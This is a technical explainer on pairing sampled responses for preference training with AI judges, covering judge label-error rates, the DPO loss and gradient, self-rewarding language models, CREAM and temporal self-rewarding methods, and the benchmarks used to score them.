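# How to pair sampled responses when an AI judge labels the preferences

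## How a preference round works and how often the judge mislabels a pair

Preference training comes late in the making of a language model, after the model has learned from large amounts of text and worked examples to write fluently and follow instructions. Examples are a poor way to teach which of several passable answers people would prefer, so preference training uses comparisons. The model gives two answers to the same prompt, an annotator picks the better one, and an update makes that answer more likely and the other less likely. The annotators were originally people, but their labels cost far more than extra model output, so many developers now have a second AI system, the judge, pick instead.

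In a preference round, a developer samples responses from the language model being trained (the policy), pairs them, has an AI judge label the better response in each pair, and updates the policy on those labels. Developers often run several rounds. After a few, the policy handles most prompts reasonably well, and its answers to any one prompt start to look alike. The judge, which had no trouble telling a good answer from a bad one, now has to tell a good answer from a slightly better one, and it mislabels more pairs. The choice of which two answers to compare then matters a good deal. A developer can widen the gap in quality by using text from another source, such as a weaker model or a human writer, but the policy then trains on text it would not have written itself.

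### One round on one prompt

For a prompt such as "Why does bread go stale?", the policy samples a candidate pool of N responses, say 8, with enough randomness that they differ. Eight responses form 28 possible pairs, and many pipelines keep only one. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) treats the pool as a graph in which every response is a point and every possible comparison is a line between two points. A pairing rule is then a probability distribution over the lines.

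The judge may be a prompted language model, which reads an instruction and the responses and writes a verdict, or a trained reward model, which outputs a number. It can score each response alone, before anyone forms pairs, or compare two responses and pick the better one. Either way, each pair has a chosen response and a rejected one. The pair has a label error if the chosen response is actually the worse one.

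He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a pipeline of this kind in *AIR*. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model already trained to follow instructions. For each prompt they took 8 responses, half from that model and half from other models, and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama or a similar-sized Qwen model score each one from 0 to 9. They built 30,000 pairs from the scored responses and trained on them for one pass. They also compared six ways of prompting the judge. Policies averaged 43.5 points over five benchmarks when the judge scored one response at a time with a minimal prompt, and 41.5 when it made a plain side-by-side comparison.

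Several pairing rules are in use:

- Best versus worst of N takes the response with the highest score as chosen and the one with the lowest as rejected.
- Random pairing draws two responses blindly from the pool and lets the judge decide which is which.
- Active selection looks for the pairs from which the policy would learn most, by some estimate made before labeling.
- Mixed pools put responses from other models next to the policy's own.
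- Weaker or degraded rejects take the rejected response from a less capable model, or from a good response that the developer has spoiled on purpose.
- Reference answers, which a human or a stronger model supplies from outside, serve as the chosen response, usually with the policy's own response as rejected.

The first three rules can work entirely with on-policy responses, which are sampled from the current policy. All other responses are off-policy, including those sampled from an earlier version of the same model. Off-policy responses introduce distribution shift, a mismatch between the responses in the training pairs and those the policy produces. For example, if a rejected response contains a blunder that the policy would make once in a million samples, the judge will label the pair correctly and the update will make the blunder even rarer, but users will probably never notice.

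### The loss and its gradient

The usual update is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method from 2023 that trains the policy on labeled pairs without a separate reinforcement-learning step. Han and colleagues lay out the reasoning behind it. Suppose that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a true reward, and that we want a policy $\pi$ that earns high reward without straying far from a frozen copy of the model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A number $\beta$ sets the price of straying. The best policy under that trade-off multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Turn this around, and a policy's own probabilities imply a reward for each response:

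$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

(There is also a term that depends only on the prompt. It cancels as soon as one compares two responses to the same prompt.)

The other ingredient is the Bradley-Terry model, an old formula for paired comparisons. It gives the probability that one item beats another as $\sigma(\text{difference in reward})$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the difference is zero. DPO puts the implied rewards into this formula and makes the observed labels as likely as possible. With $y^+$ for the chosen response and $y^-$ for the rejected one, the loss on one pair is

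$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \hat r(x,y^+) - \hat r(x,y^-)$$

The margin $m$ is positive when training has raised the chosen response relative to the rejected one, compared with where the reference model had them. Differentiating gives the gradient, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes in a form equivalent to

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = -\beta \cdot \sigma(-m) \cdot \big[\nabla \log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y^- \mid x)\big]$$

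Besides the constant $\beta$, the factors here are a weight and a direction, and a pairing rule affects them differently.

The weight $\sigma(-m)$ determines how strongly a pair affects the policy. At a margin of 2 the weight is 0.12, so a pair that the policy already gets right has little effect. At a margin of −2 it is 0.88. When training starts from the reference model, the policy is identical to it and every margin is zero, so every pair starts with a weight of one half, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) points out in its derivation. The formula does not include the quality gap, the true difference in quality between the two responses, so a pair with one superb response and one useless one starts with the same weight as a pair whose responses the judge found nearly equal.

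Mislabeled pairs also start with a weight of one half. If the policy learns from the correctly labeled pairs to favor the better kind of answer, its margin on a mislabeled pair becomes negative, because the label marks the worse answer as preferred. The weight on that pair then rises above one half, while the weight on the correctly labeled pairs falls.

The update's direction is the difference between two gradients. The first is the change to the model's parameters that makes the chosen response more likely, the second is the same for the rejected response, and subtracting removes whatever they have in common. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* shows that for a simplified policy whose preferences depend linearly on features of the response, this direction is just the difference between the two responses' features. If both answers about stale bread explain starch crystallization and only one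 mentions the freezer, the update changes how strongly the model favors mentioning the freezer. The model learns almost nothing from two nearly identical answers, whichever one is labeled better. If the rejected response comes from another model, the difference also includes that model's habits of phrasing and layout, which may have little to do with why the response was worse.

Label errors weaken the average training signal. Suppose the judge mislabels a pair with probability $e$. At the start of training, a wrong label pushes the policy as hard as a correct one but in the opposite direction, so the average push is $(1-e) - e = 1 - 2e$ times what a perfect judge would give. An error rate of 20% leaves 60% of the push. At 44%, only 12% is left, and the developer would need many more pairs to get the same movement from such noisy labels.

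### How the pairing rule changes the error rate

A simple model shows how $e$ depends on the pairing rule. In this model, the judge's score for a response is the response's true quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent, and both are normally distributed over the responses to one prompt. Let $r$ be the correlation between score and quality within the prompt, which ranges from 0 for a useless judge to 1 for a perfect one.

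Draw two responses at random. The difference in their scores and the difference in their quality are then jointly normal, centered on zero, with the same correlation $r$. The label is wrong when the two differences have opposite signs. One can picture both differences as the readings of a single random point in a plane along two axes, with an angle of $\arccos(r)$ between the axes. The point is equally likely to lie in any direction. The readings disagree in sign only when it falls into one of two opposite wedges, each as wide as that angle, so

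$$P(\text{error, random pair}) = \frac{\arccos(r)}{\pi}$$

Now take the best and the worst of N by score. Their score gap is no longer an ordinary draw, because the rule has picked the extremes. Write $d$ for the gap in standard deviations of the score. Given that gap, the expected difference in quality is $r \cdot d$ standard deviations of quality, and the uncertainty around it has standard deviation $\sqrt{2(1-r^2)}$. The label is wrong if the true difference falls below zero:

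$$P(\text{error, best versus worst}) = \Phi\left(\frac{-r \cdot d}{\sqrt{2(1-r^2)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 8 responses the mean gap is 2.85 standard deviations, and putting that in gives the last column below.

| Correlation r | Random pair | Best versus worst of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 44% | 34% |

These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast for any real pipeline. Even within the model, the error rates in the last column are slightly too low, because they use the mean gap, and prompts with small gaps add more errors than prompts with large gaps remove. Averaging over all gaps raises the 0.4% to about 1.5% and the 12% to 13–14%, and leaves the 34% nearly unchanged.

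With a good judge, pairing the best response with the worst nearly eliminates label errors. With a poor judge it still helps, but a third of the pairs are labeled backwards. The value of $r$ depends on how the spread of true quality in the pool compares with the size of the judge's error, so it can fall even if the judge gets no worse. At $r = 0.8$, the judge's error is three quarters as large as the spread of quality. If the responses converge until their quality varies half as much, while the judge's error stays the same, $r$ falls to 0.55. If the spread halves again, $r$ falls to 0.32. Over those two steps, the share of mislabeled pairs rises from 20% to 31% to 40% for random pairs, and from 0.4% to 9% to 25% for best versus worst of 8. Experiments over successive rounds have measured the gaps between responses shrinking in this way.

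This all assumes that the judge's errors are independent. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual ways judges violate this assumption, which are favoring longer answers, answers in a particular position (first or second), and certain formatting. If a judge favors length and the longer answers to a prompt are also better, its errors are positively correlated with quality, and the formula overstates how often it mislabels a pair. If the extra length is padding, the formula understates how often this happens.

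The error rate is also no longer the right measure. In the model, the score gap between the best and worst responses is partly quality and partly error, and error accounts for $1 - r^2$ of it, or three quarters at $r = 0.5$. Random errors do limited harm because, over thousands of prompts, they push the policy in no consistent direction. But errors that come from a preference for length all push the policy toward longer answers. Random pairs also carry this bias, but best-versus-worst pairing makes it stronger by selecting the responses the judge scores highest and lowest.

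### Measured accuracy by size of gap

The most detailed recent measurement is in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026). It covers 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of different models. Each prompt had four reasonable responses from Llama models and one deliberately bad one. GPT-5 scored the responses from 0 to 100, and Landesberg checked its scores against reference labels already in the data.

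Across all the reasonable responses, scores and labels correlated at 0.47, but within a prompt the correlation was only 0.27. Most of the variation is between prompts (some get poor answers from every model). Detecting these differences raises a judge's overall correlation but doesn't help it decide which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Anyone who puts a published judge correlation into the formulas above should check whether it was measured across all responses or within prompts.

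At $r = 0.27$ the formula predicts errors on 41% of random pairs. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two thirds of the pairs were tied. Where its scores did differ, they put the wrong response first 32% of the time, and if one counts ties as coin flips the error rate comes to 45%. The formula lands between the two, which is about as well as a model with no ties in it could do. (Landesberg uses the same normal-error model in an appendix, to predict how much of the possible gain a judge captures when it picks the best of N. It predicts 27%, and the measured figure was 21%.)

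For 7,000 pairs, Landesberg then showed GPT-5 both responses together and asked which was better. Ties fell from 60% to 4%. On the 3,662 pairs where the separate scores had tied but the reference labels differed, the direct comparison agreed with the labels 78.5% of the time. Accuracy rose steadily with the gap between the labels, from 66.3% for small gaps to 94.1% for large ones. The judge therefore mislabeled about one in three near-ties (pairs whose quality gap is small relative to the judge's error) and about one in seventeen clear-cut pairs.

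Judges' scores often bunch together. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judge models rate the chosen and rejected responses of an existing preference dataset. On a five-point scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama gave the chosen response a strictly higher rating in only 50.1% of pairs. The evidence is mixed on whether comparing responses side by side is better. A study by He and colleagues got better policies from separate scores. In a smaller test by Landesberg, where GPT-5 picked the best of four responses, comparing every pair did somewhat worse than scoring each response once. Yang and colleagues tested nine models and found that a judge's scores were consistent with its own direct comparisons in only 46 to 66% of cases.

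Judges also differ a great deal. On a shared sample of 500 prompts, Landesberg found within-prompt correlations from 0.23 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.70 for GPT-5.2. In the simple model, those correlations correspond to error rates of 43% and 25% on random pairs, and about 32% and 2% on best versus worst of 8. All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The reference labels are a proxy for true quality, so part of a judge's correlation with them may reflect shared taste. The four reasonable responses came from several models that differed in prompt or size, whereas a preference round often draws all its responses from one model. Landesberg tested the single-model case on only 24 prompts, with a cheaper judge, and found a within-prompt correlation of 0.29.

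In the same data, GPT-5's scores ordered pairs correctly 98.2% of the time when one response was the deliberately bad one. Adding such pairs to the test set raises overall agreement from 67.6% to 88.2%, though the judge is no better at the hard pairs. Rules that bring in poor responses add these easier pairs, so a low error rate in a preference dataset may reflect the choice of pairs more than the judge's accuracy.

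Brocai and Becker (2026) studied the same question in *Pair Difficulty Matters* by measuring consistency. They gave six small judge models pairs of texts that people had already rated, asked for each verdict twice with the order swapped, and counted how often the judge chose the same text both times. On school reading texts, GPT-5.4-mini did so for 66% of the quarter of pairs with the closest ratings and 96% of the quarter with the most distant ratings. All six judges were more consistent when the ratings were further apart, on both the reading texts and a second set of student essays. A consistent judge can still be wrong, but if its verdict flips when the texts change places, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong.

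Brocai and Becker argue that errors on close pairs matter little, since they average out when the aim is to rank many texts. That carries over to training only in part. A mislabeled near-tie does little direct damage, as the two responses are about equally good. It still enters the DPO loss at full weight, though, and uses up a pair that could have taught the policy something. (A close pair with a correct label can be quite informative, which is the case for active selection.)

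An AI judge asked to pick the better of two responses will usually pick one, even when it has no grounds for preferring it. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini kept picking winners between responses that they scored nearly equally when rating them separately. The average gaps were 0.19 and 0.36 points, respectively, on a ten-point scale. Many of those verdicts changed when the models were asked the same question again. A preference dataset records each such verdict only as a "chosen" and a "rejected" response.

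Not every study finds such a clean rise in accuracy. In *Elo-Evolve* (2026), which grouped pairs by how many quality grades lay between them, side-by-side comparison was right 55.1% of the time at one grade apart, 63.5% at two, 64.4% at three and 56.2% at four. The last figure rests on 53 pairs, too few to tell a real drop from chance. The low accuracy at all four gaps is more striking. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) compared a judge with the majority verdict of human readers on which of two arguments was more persuasive. Agreement rose only slightly with the size of the gap, from 70.6% for small and medium gaps to 75.0% for large ones. But the study measured the gap using the judge's own earlier comparisons. If the judge's idea of persuasiveness differs from the readers', they may not see a large gap where the judge does. The readers agreed with one another on only 56% of comparisons, so there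 may not have been much true quality to measure.

In *ReFigBench* (2026), models rebuild scientific figures as editable slides. The judge agreed with human preferences on 65.1% of the closer matchups, those within the same pair of system configurations, and on 75.3% of the rest. For AI-labeled training data, *Curriculum-RLAIF* (2025) reports that labels from Llama-3.3-70B became noisier as the pairs became harder.

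The judge's accuracy rises with the quality gap between the two responses wherever something other than the judge measures that gap well. How steeply it rises depends on the task. For open-ended chat, the best available guide is Landesberg's range of roughly 67% to 95%. For matters of taste, the judge may mislabel many pairs even when the gap is wide.

### The benchmarks that score the result

Most experiments on pairing rules evaluate a rule by how well the trained policy does on a benchmark, commonly AlpacaEval 2 or Arena-Hard. In AlpacaEval 2, the policy responds to a fixed set of instructions, and a language-model judge chooses between each response and a baseline model's. Because the judge is biased toward long answers, researchers usually report the length-controlled win rate, which estimates the share of comparisons the policy would have won if length had no effect. Arena-Hard works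 similarly but uses harder prompts drawn from real users.

AI judges both label the training pairs and score the benchmark. The benchmark averages over hundreds of prompts, so a judge that is often wrong about single answers can still rank whole models properly if its errors are independent of the training judge's. Errors that the two judges share are a more serious problem. If both favor confident headings and bullet points, a pairing rule that exaggerates this bias will produce a policy that uses more headings and scores higher. The length correction addresses only one such bias.

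Agreement among several AI judges doesn't help much either. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five of them, including GPT-4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, with three human raters on questions about culture. For the general quality of an answer, the judges agreed with the humans 88% as well as the humans agreed with each other. On two scales that were more subjective, this fell to 58% and 66%. A gain of a point or two on AlpacaEval 2 is therefore weak evidence that people would prefer the new policy, and it is weakest when the benchmark's judge, or a closely related model, also labeled the training pairs. Benchmarks with checkable answers, such as mathematics or code that has to pass tests, avoid this problem, but they cover only a small part of what preference training is for.

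## Best versus worst under the model's own judgment, and the shrinking gap in later rounds

The policy can also be the judge in a preference round, since a model that follows instructions can follow a prompt to score its own answers. Researchers have run best-versus-worst pairing this way since early 2024, and some of their experiments ran for enough rounds to measure how the gap between chosen and rejected responses shrinks.

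### Self-Rewarding Language Models

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 70B on good answers to instructions and on worked examples of grading, so that it could both answer prompts and judge the answers. In each preference round, the model sampled four responses to every new prompt, scored them, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. Yuan and colleagues dropped the pair if the two scores were equal. They then trained the model on the remaining pairs with DPO, and the resulting model sampled and judged responses in the next round.

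*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reprints the scoring prompt, which is additive. A response earns one point for each of five criteria, in order: being relevant, addressing a substantial part of the question, answering its basic elements usefully, being comprehensive and well organized in the voice of an AI assistant, and being an expert answer with nothing superfluous. The judge writes a justification of up to 100 words and then gives the total. These criteria separate bad answers from decent ones quite well, but once every response to a prompt is a decent answer in an assistant's voice, their scores can differ only in the last point or two.

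On AlpacaEval 2, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% before the first preference round to 15.4% after it and 20.4% after the second. These are raw win rates, since the benchmark had no length correction yet, and the model's answers more than doubled in average length over those rounds. The model also became a slightly better judge, agreeing with human rankings on about 82% of held-out pairs, up from 79%. But the held-out pairs stayed the same each round, while the pairs it labeled for its own training probably got harder.

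### What coarse scores cost

A five-point scale produces many ties. Yuan and colleagues reduced them by scoring each response three times and averaging, which gives steps of a third of a point. Zhou and colleagues reran the procedure on two versions of Mistral-7B, again with four responses per prompt, and counted the pairs that remained. The plain version, after light fine-tuning, gave 3,696, 3,588 and 3,646 pairs in three rounds. The version Mistral had already trained to follow instructions gave 3,075, 2,957 and 3,168. Judges that output a continuous number gave 4,000 pairs every round. Coarse scores therefore eliminated 8 to 10% of the pairs with the weaker model and 21 to 26% with the stronger one, probably because more of the stronger model's answers earned the same high score.

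A prompt drops out only if all four responses get the same score, so these counts understate how often scores tie. If three of the four share the top score, the rule picks one of them arbitrarily. Dropping a prompt when all four scores tie loses little, though, because the judge would have mislabeled many of the pairs from such prompts.

In these runs the bigger problem was wrong labels on the pairs that survived. Zhou and colleagues tested the judges on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which the better response is known. Excluding ties, the plain Mistral judge was right about 50% of the time and the instruction-tuned one about 60%. If they did no better on their own training pairs, label errors would have canceled all of the useful training signal for the plain model and four fifths of it for the instruction-tuned one. The benchmark results fit this. The plain model's length-controlled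 win rate rose from 10.7% to 12.6% after one round but fell back to 10.7% after three. The instruction-tuned model's raw win rate rose from 16.1% to 28.4%, but its average answer grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters, and its length-controlled rate ended at 24.0%, half a point above where it started.

Zhou and colleagues also had the plain model rank its responses by the reward its own probabilities imply, the quantity $\hat r$ in the DPO loss. This reached 14.2% after three rounds, and an outside reward model reached 15.9%. Both used highest-versus-lowest pairs and had no ties, so some of the gain may come from having more pairs, but better labels are the more likely explanation. Their proposed method trains the model so that its prompted judgments and implied rewards agree, and uses only pairs on which they do. It reached 24.9% with two responses drawn at random from the four. Because the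 method changes the judge and the loss along with the pairing rule, its result is weak evidence about pairing, but it does show that a policy can improve a good deal without extreme pairs.

### CREAM's discount for unstable rankings

If the labels are unreliable, a developer can keep the pairs and train on them less confidently. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) estimates how far to trust the labels by checking whether the model from one round earlier ranks the same responses in the same order. Small changes in the model should often flip the order of two responses that are about equally good.

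They sample five responses per prompt and rank them by implied reward, once with the current model and once with its predecessor. Five responses form ten pairs. Kendall's tau, a standard measure of agreement between rankings, is the number of pairs that both models order the same way minus the number they order differently, divided by the total. If they agree on eight of the ten, tau is 0.6. CREAM rescales this to the share of agreeing pairs, here 0.8, and averages over all prompts to get one consistency rate $C$ for the whole round. The best and worst responses by the current ranking still form the pair, but the loss counts each label as correct with weight $C$ and as reversed with weight $1-C$:

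$$\mathcal{L} = -C \log \sigma(m) - (1-C)\log \sigma(-m)$$

The slope of this loss with respect to the margin $m$ is $\sigma(m) - C$, so the loss stops widening the margin when $\sigma(m)$ reaches $C$. At a consistency rate of 0.92, that happens at a margin of about 2.4. Ordinary DPO keeps widening the margin indefinitely on every pair, including the mislabeled ones.

On a Llama 3 model, ordinary self-rewarding raised the average score over five question-answering and mathematics benchmarks from 80.2 to 81.0 in the first preference round. The average then fell, slowly at first, to 68.6 after the fifth. With CREAM, it peaked at 83.7 in the third round and was still 82.7 after the fifth. Llama 2, a weaker model, started at 49.4 and fell to 40.1 after two rounds of ordinary self-rewarding, but rose to 50.5 with CREAM. The benchmarks have checkable answers, but most of the training prompts came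 from their training sets, so the test covers a narrow range of tasks.

The motivation for CREAM is that near-ties deserve less trust than clear-cut pairs, but the method uses one consistency rate per round, so it lowers confidence equally on every pair. Consistent labels can also be wrong, because a model trained on its predecessor's labels will tend to repeat its predecessor's mistakes. The average consistency rate jumped to 0.92 in the second round, but no self-judging model that Wang, He and colleagues tested ranked more than about 70% of pairs correctly.

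The first round is puzzling because the benchmark average rose even though the average consistency rate was 0.39. By the slope above, any rate under one half pulls the policy toward the responses labeled as rejected. Wang, He and colleagues consider the figure acceptable. The original model has no earlier version to serve as its reference, so its ranking uses raw probability instead of implied reward, and some of the disagreement may come from that mismatch.

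### The same rule in 2026

Developers still pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest, but with more safeguards. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Japanese consortium trained two open models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters. For each prompt, the model being trained sampled four responses, and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, scored them. There was only one DPO stage and the judge was a separate model, so the trained model did not judge its own responses and there were no later rounds in which they could converge.

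The judge scored helpfulness from 1 to 10 and used a separate five-point scale for safety prompts. When several responses tied for the highest score, Liu and colleagues picked one at random as the chosen response. When several tied for the lowest, they used at most two as rejected responses, so one prompt could supply two pairs. They kept a helpfulness pair only if the top score was above 6 and the gap was at least 2 points. For safety pairs, the top score had to be above 3 and the gap at least 1. The minimum gap removes many near-ties before training, and the minimum top score keeps the policy from learning to imitate the better of two poor answers.

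They also excluded every pair in which one final answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. This filter limits how much of the judge's bias toward longer answers the policy can learn. It doesn't remove the bias, because the chosen answer can still be up to 50% longer in every pair.

About 155,000 pairs remained for the smaller model and 144,000 for the larger. Both models can reason at length before answering, and some sources yielded far fewer pairs at the highest reasoning setting. For the smaller model, one set of mathematics prompts yielded 5,000 pairs at the low setting and 874 at the high one. Longer reasoning may make the answers more uniformly correct, which would leave fewer pairs with a large score gap. But Liu and colleagues also dropped any response longer than 64,000 tokens (word fragments), which would mostly affect the high setting.

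### A ninefold fall in the score gap

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the shrinking gap in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They ran four rounds of self-rewarding training on Llama-3.1-8B and had GPT-4o-mini score each round's chosen and rejected responses with a five-point prompt like Yuan's. They used an outside scorer because the policy's own standards change as it trains. Over the four rounds, the average gap shrank to a ninth of its initial value. The last-layer features of the two responses, the vectors from which the model predicts the next word, also became more alike, as measured by cosine similarity.

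The gap probably fell because the responses became more similar in quality and the policy became worse at finding the best and worst among them. In the simple model of judge error, the expected quality gap between the extremes is proportional to the spread of quality times the judge's within-prompt correlation, and that correlation falls as the spread narrows. If the correlation starts at 0.8, the gap falls ninefold when the spread shrinks by a factor of less than four, because the correlation also drops to about 0.33. A quarter of the best-versus-worst pairs would then be mislabeled. The five-point scale may exaggerate the fall, since responses that all score near 5 have little room to differ.

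The policy still improved on AlpacaEval in every round. Its raw win rate rose from 6.0% at the start to 11.0%, 15.7%, 17.1% and 19.7% after the four rounds, and its length-controlled win rate also rose each time. On Arena-Hard and on MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations, the score peaked in the third round and fell slightly in the fourth. Training slowed down in Wang, Wang and colleagues' own runs, although they write that the vanishing signal makes it collapse. The CREAM experiments, which showed steep declines, used a different way of judging and narrower benchmarks, and bad labels could have caused those declines even if the signal had not weakened.

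### What the gradient bound proves

Wang, Wang and colleagues support their account with a theorem about the direction of the DPO update, which is the difference between the gradients of the two responses. Write $h^+$ and $h^-$ for the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses. The theorem states that

$$\big\|\nabla \log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y^- \mid x)\big\| \le K \cdot \|h^+ - h^-\|$$

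The proof treats the gradient as a smooth function of the representation. Between $h^-$ and $h^+$, the gradient changes by at most $K$ times the distance between them, where $K$ is its maximum rate of change along the straight line connecting them. If the two representations converge and $K$ stays bounded, the update shrinks to zero.

This makes precise the idea that a model learns almost nothing from two nearly identical answers. It says much less about real training runs:

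- The value of $K$ depends on the pair, and Wang, Wang and colleagues don't estimate it. The bound therefore gives no figure for how much signal is lost at the similarity they measured.
- The proof treats a text as a point in a continuous space and holds the map from text to representation fixed. Real text is discrete, and the representation changes whenever the parameters do.
- Distance between representations is not the quality gap. Two solutions to a mathematics problem may differ in a single digit that makes one of them wrong, and two equally good essays may have hardly a sentence in common.
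- A smaller gradient need not mean smaller steps. AdamW, the optimizer in the CREAM, SCIR (Zhou and colleagues' method) and LLM-jp-4 runs, divides each update by a running measure of recent gradient sizes, which largely undoes a uniform shrinkage. The damage comes when the useful part of the gradient shrinks relative to the noise from label errors.

In an appendix, Wang, Wang and colleagues argue that pairs from models of different ages keep the margin large and positive, so the gradient stays strong. But their formula implies that the gradient's weight falls toward zero as the margin grows. The case for such pairs therefore has to rest on the direction of the update and the accuracy of the labels.

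### Rejecting old responses and choosing newer ones

Their remedy takes the rejected response from the past and the chosen response from slightly in the future. For each prompt in a round, it works as follows:

1. The current model and the initial model, which has had no preference training, each write seven responses. The current model scores all fourteen.
2. The current model's highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one. The initial model's lowest-scoring response becomes the rejected one if it scores below everything the current model wrote. Otherwise the current model's own lowest-scoring response is used. A pair survives only if the chosen response has the higher score.
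3. DPO on these pairs turns the current model into a temporary successor.
4. The successor writes seven responses to the same prompts, and the current model scores them. If the best of these beats the existing chosen response, it takes its place. The rejected response stays the same.
5. Training goes back to the current model and runs DPO on the improved pairs. The result is the policy for the next round, and the successor has no further use.

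Each round of this method takes two DPO runs, so Wang, Wang and colleagues compared two rounds of it with four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. They also ran four rounds using the old rejected responses but not the successor. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates for Llama-3.1-8B, with length-controlled rates in parentheses.

| After round | Self-rewarding | Old rejected responses alone |
|---|---|---|
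| Start | 5.96% (8.73%) | 5.96% (8.73%) |
| 1 | 10.99% (13.29%) | 11.61% (14.35%) |
| 2 | 15.71% (17.00%) | 19.69% (20.96%) |
| 3 | 17.08% (17.54%) | 27.20% (24.75%) |
| 4 | 19.69% (19.92%) | 29.06% (25.73%) |

The full method finished its second and last round with a raw win rate of 29.44% (27.94% length-controlled), compared with 29.06% raw for old rejected responses alone. Old rejected responses therefore account for nearly all of the gain in raw win rate and about 70% of the gain in length-controlled rate. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 29% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the difference between 29.06% and 29.44% is well within that error. On Arena-Hard, self-rewarding scored 8.8, old rejected responses alone scored 13.4, and the full method scored 14.6. Adding the successor may help a little, and with it the method reaches the same level in half as many rounds.

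The timing of the gains supports the explanation. In the first round, the current model is still the initial model, so the "old" responses are seven more samples from the same source. They make the lowest score a little lower, and the win rate barely changes. The advantage appears in the second and third rounds, once the policy has moved away from its starting point. By the fourth round, the gain from old responses is smaller than the gain from ordinary self-rewarding, possibly because the policy has become so unlikely to make the initial model's mistakes that training against them has little effect, a common problem with off-policy text.

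Wang, Wang and colleagues also tested fixing the chosen response instead of the rejected one. Their SPIN baseline, which used reference answers from the dataset as chosen and the policy's own responses as rejected, rose only from 6.0% to 6.8% after four rounds. Pairing the reference answer with the policy's lowest-scoring response gave 7.2%. The labels may hold the policy back once its responses are better than the fixed chosen answers, whereas fixed rejected answers stay correctly labeled as the policy improves. Training only on the policy's best response, with no rejected response, peaked at 7.3% and then declined.

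### Other models and outside judges

The next table compares the final rounds of ordinary self-rewarding and the full method across models. In the last two rows, AutoJ, a model family built for judging, replaces the policy as judge throughout training.

| Model and judge | Raw win rate, self-rewarding → full method | Length-controlled, self-rewarding → full method |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, itself | 3.42% → 8.20% | 3.37% → 3.41% |
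| Llama-3.1-8B, itself | 19.69% → 29.44% | 19.92% → 27.94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, itself | 18.14% → 35.90% | 21.53% → 34.01% |
| Mistral-7B, itself | 27.58% → 35.16% | 25.48% → 30.58% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, itself | 32.91% → 33.66% | 35.57% → 38.70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AutoJ-6B | 22.36% → 28.57% | 20.95% → 22.30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AutoJ-13B | 28.94% → 35.40% | 19.59% → 19.87% |

At 70 billion parameters, the method adds less than a point to the raw win rate and about three points to the length-controlled rate. Ordinary self-rewarding was still improving at that size, and its Arena-Hard score rose from 13.0 to 38.9 over four rounds. A larger model may judge its own close pairs better and so lose less as the gap narrows. Wang, Wang and colleagues report the gap's ninefold fall only for the 8-billion-parameter model, so their data can't show whether it shrank less at 70 billion.

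They conclude that the method wins whichever model does the judging, which is true of raw win rates and Arena-Hard scores. After the length correction, its final advantage is eight points with self-judgment, but only 1.4 with AutoJ-6B and 0.3 with AutoJ-13B. With AutoJ-13B, the full method reached a length-controlled win rate of 26.6% in the first round. In the second round, its raw win rate rose by four points while its length-controlled rate fell by almost seven, as one would expect if the policy was mostly learning to write longer answers. This pipeline has no length filter like the one in LLM-jp-4.

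The full method also did better on tests with checkable answers, but by small margins. The 8-billion-parameter model solved 56.3% of grade-school math problems with the full method and 55.0% with ordinary self-rewarding. On 164 programming problems, the figures were 26.2% and 23.8%, a difference of four problems. Neither result would mean much alone, but both are consistent with the larger gains on chat benchmarks.

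There is good evidence that old rejected responses help models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that judge their own responses. It is unclear how much they help with a competent outside judge or a large model.

### Why similar pairs can make the chosen response less likely

Besides a weak update, training on close pairs risks lowering the chosen response's probability, which researchers call likelihood displacement. DPO rewards the policy for widening the difference between the two responses' probabilities, and that difference can grow while both probabilities fall.

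A short calculation shows when it happens. Write $g^+$ and $g^-$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small DPO step moves the parameters along $g^+ - g^-$, and to first order the log-probabilities change in proportion to

$$\Delta \log \pi(y^+) \propto \|g^+\|^2 - g^+ \cdot g^-, \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y^-) \propto g^+ \cdot g^- - \|g^-\|^2$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives $\|g^+ - g^-\|^2$, which is never negative, so the margin always grows or stays the same. But the chosen response becomes less likely whenever $g^+ \cdot g^-$ exceeds $\|g^+\|^2$. This requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient to have the larger norm.

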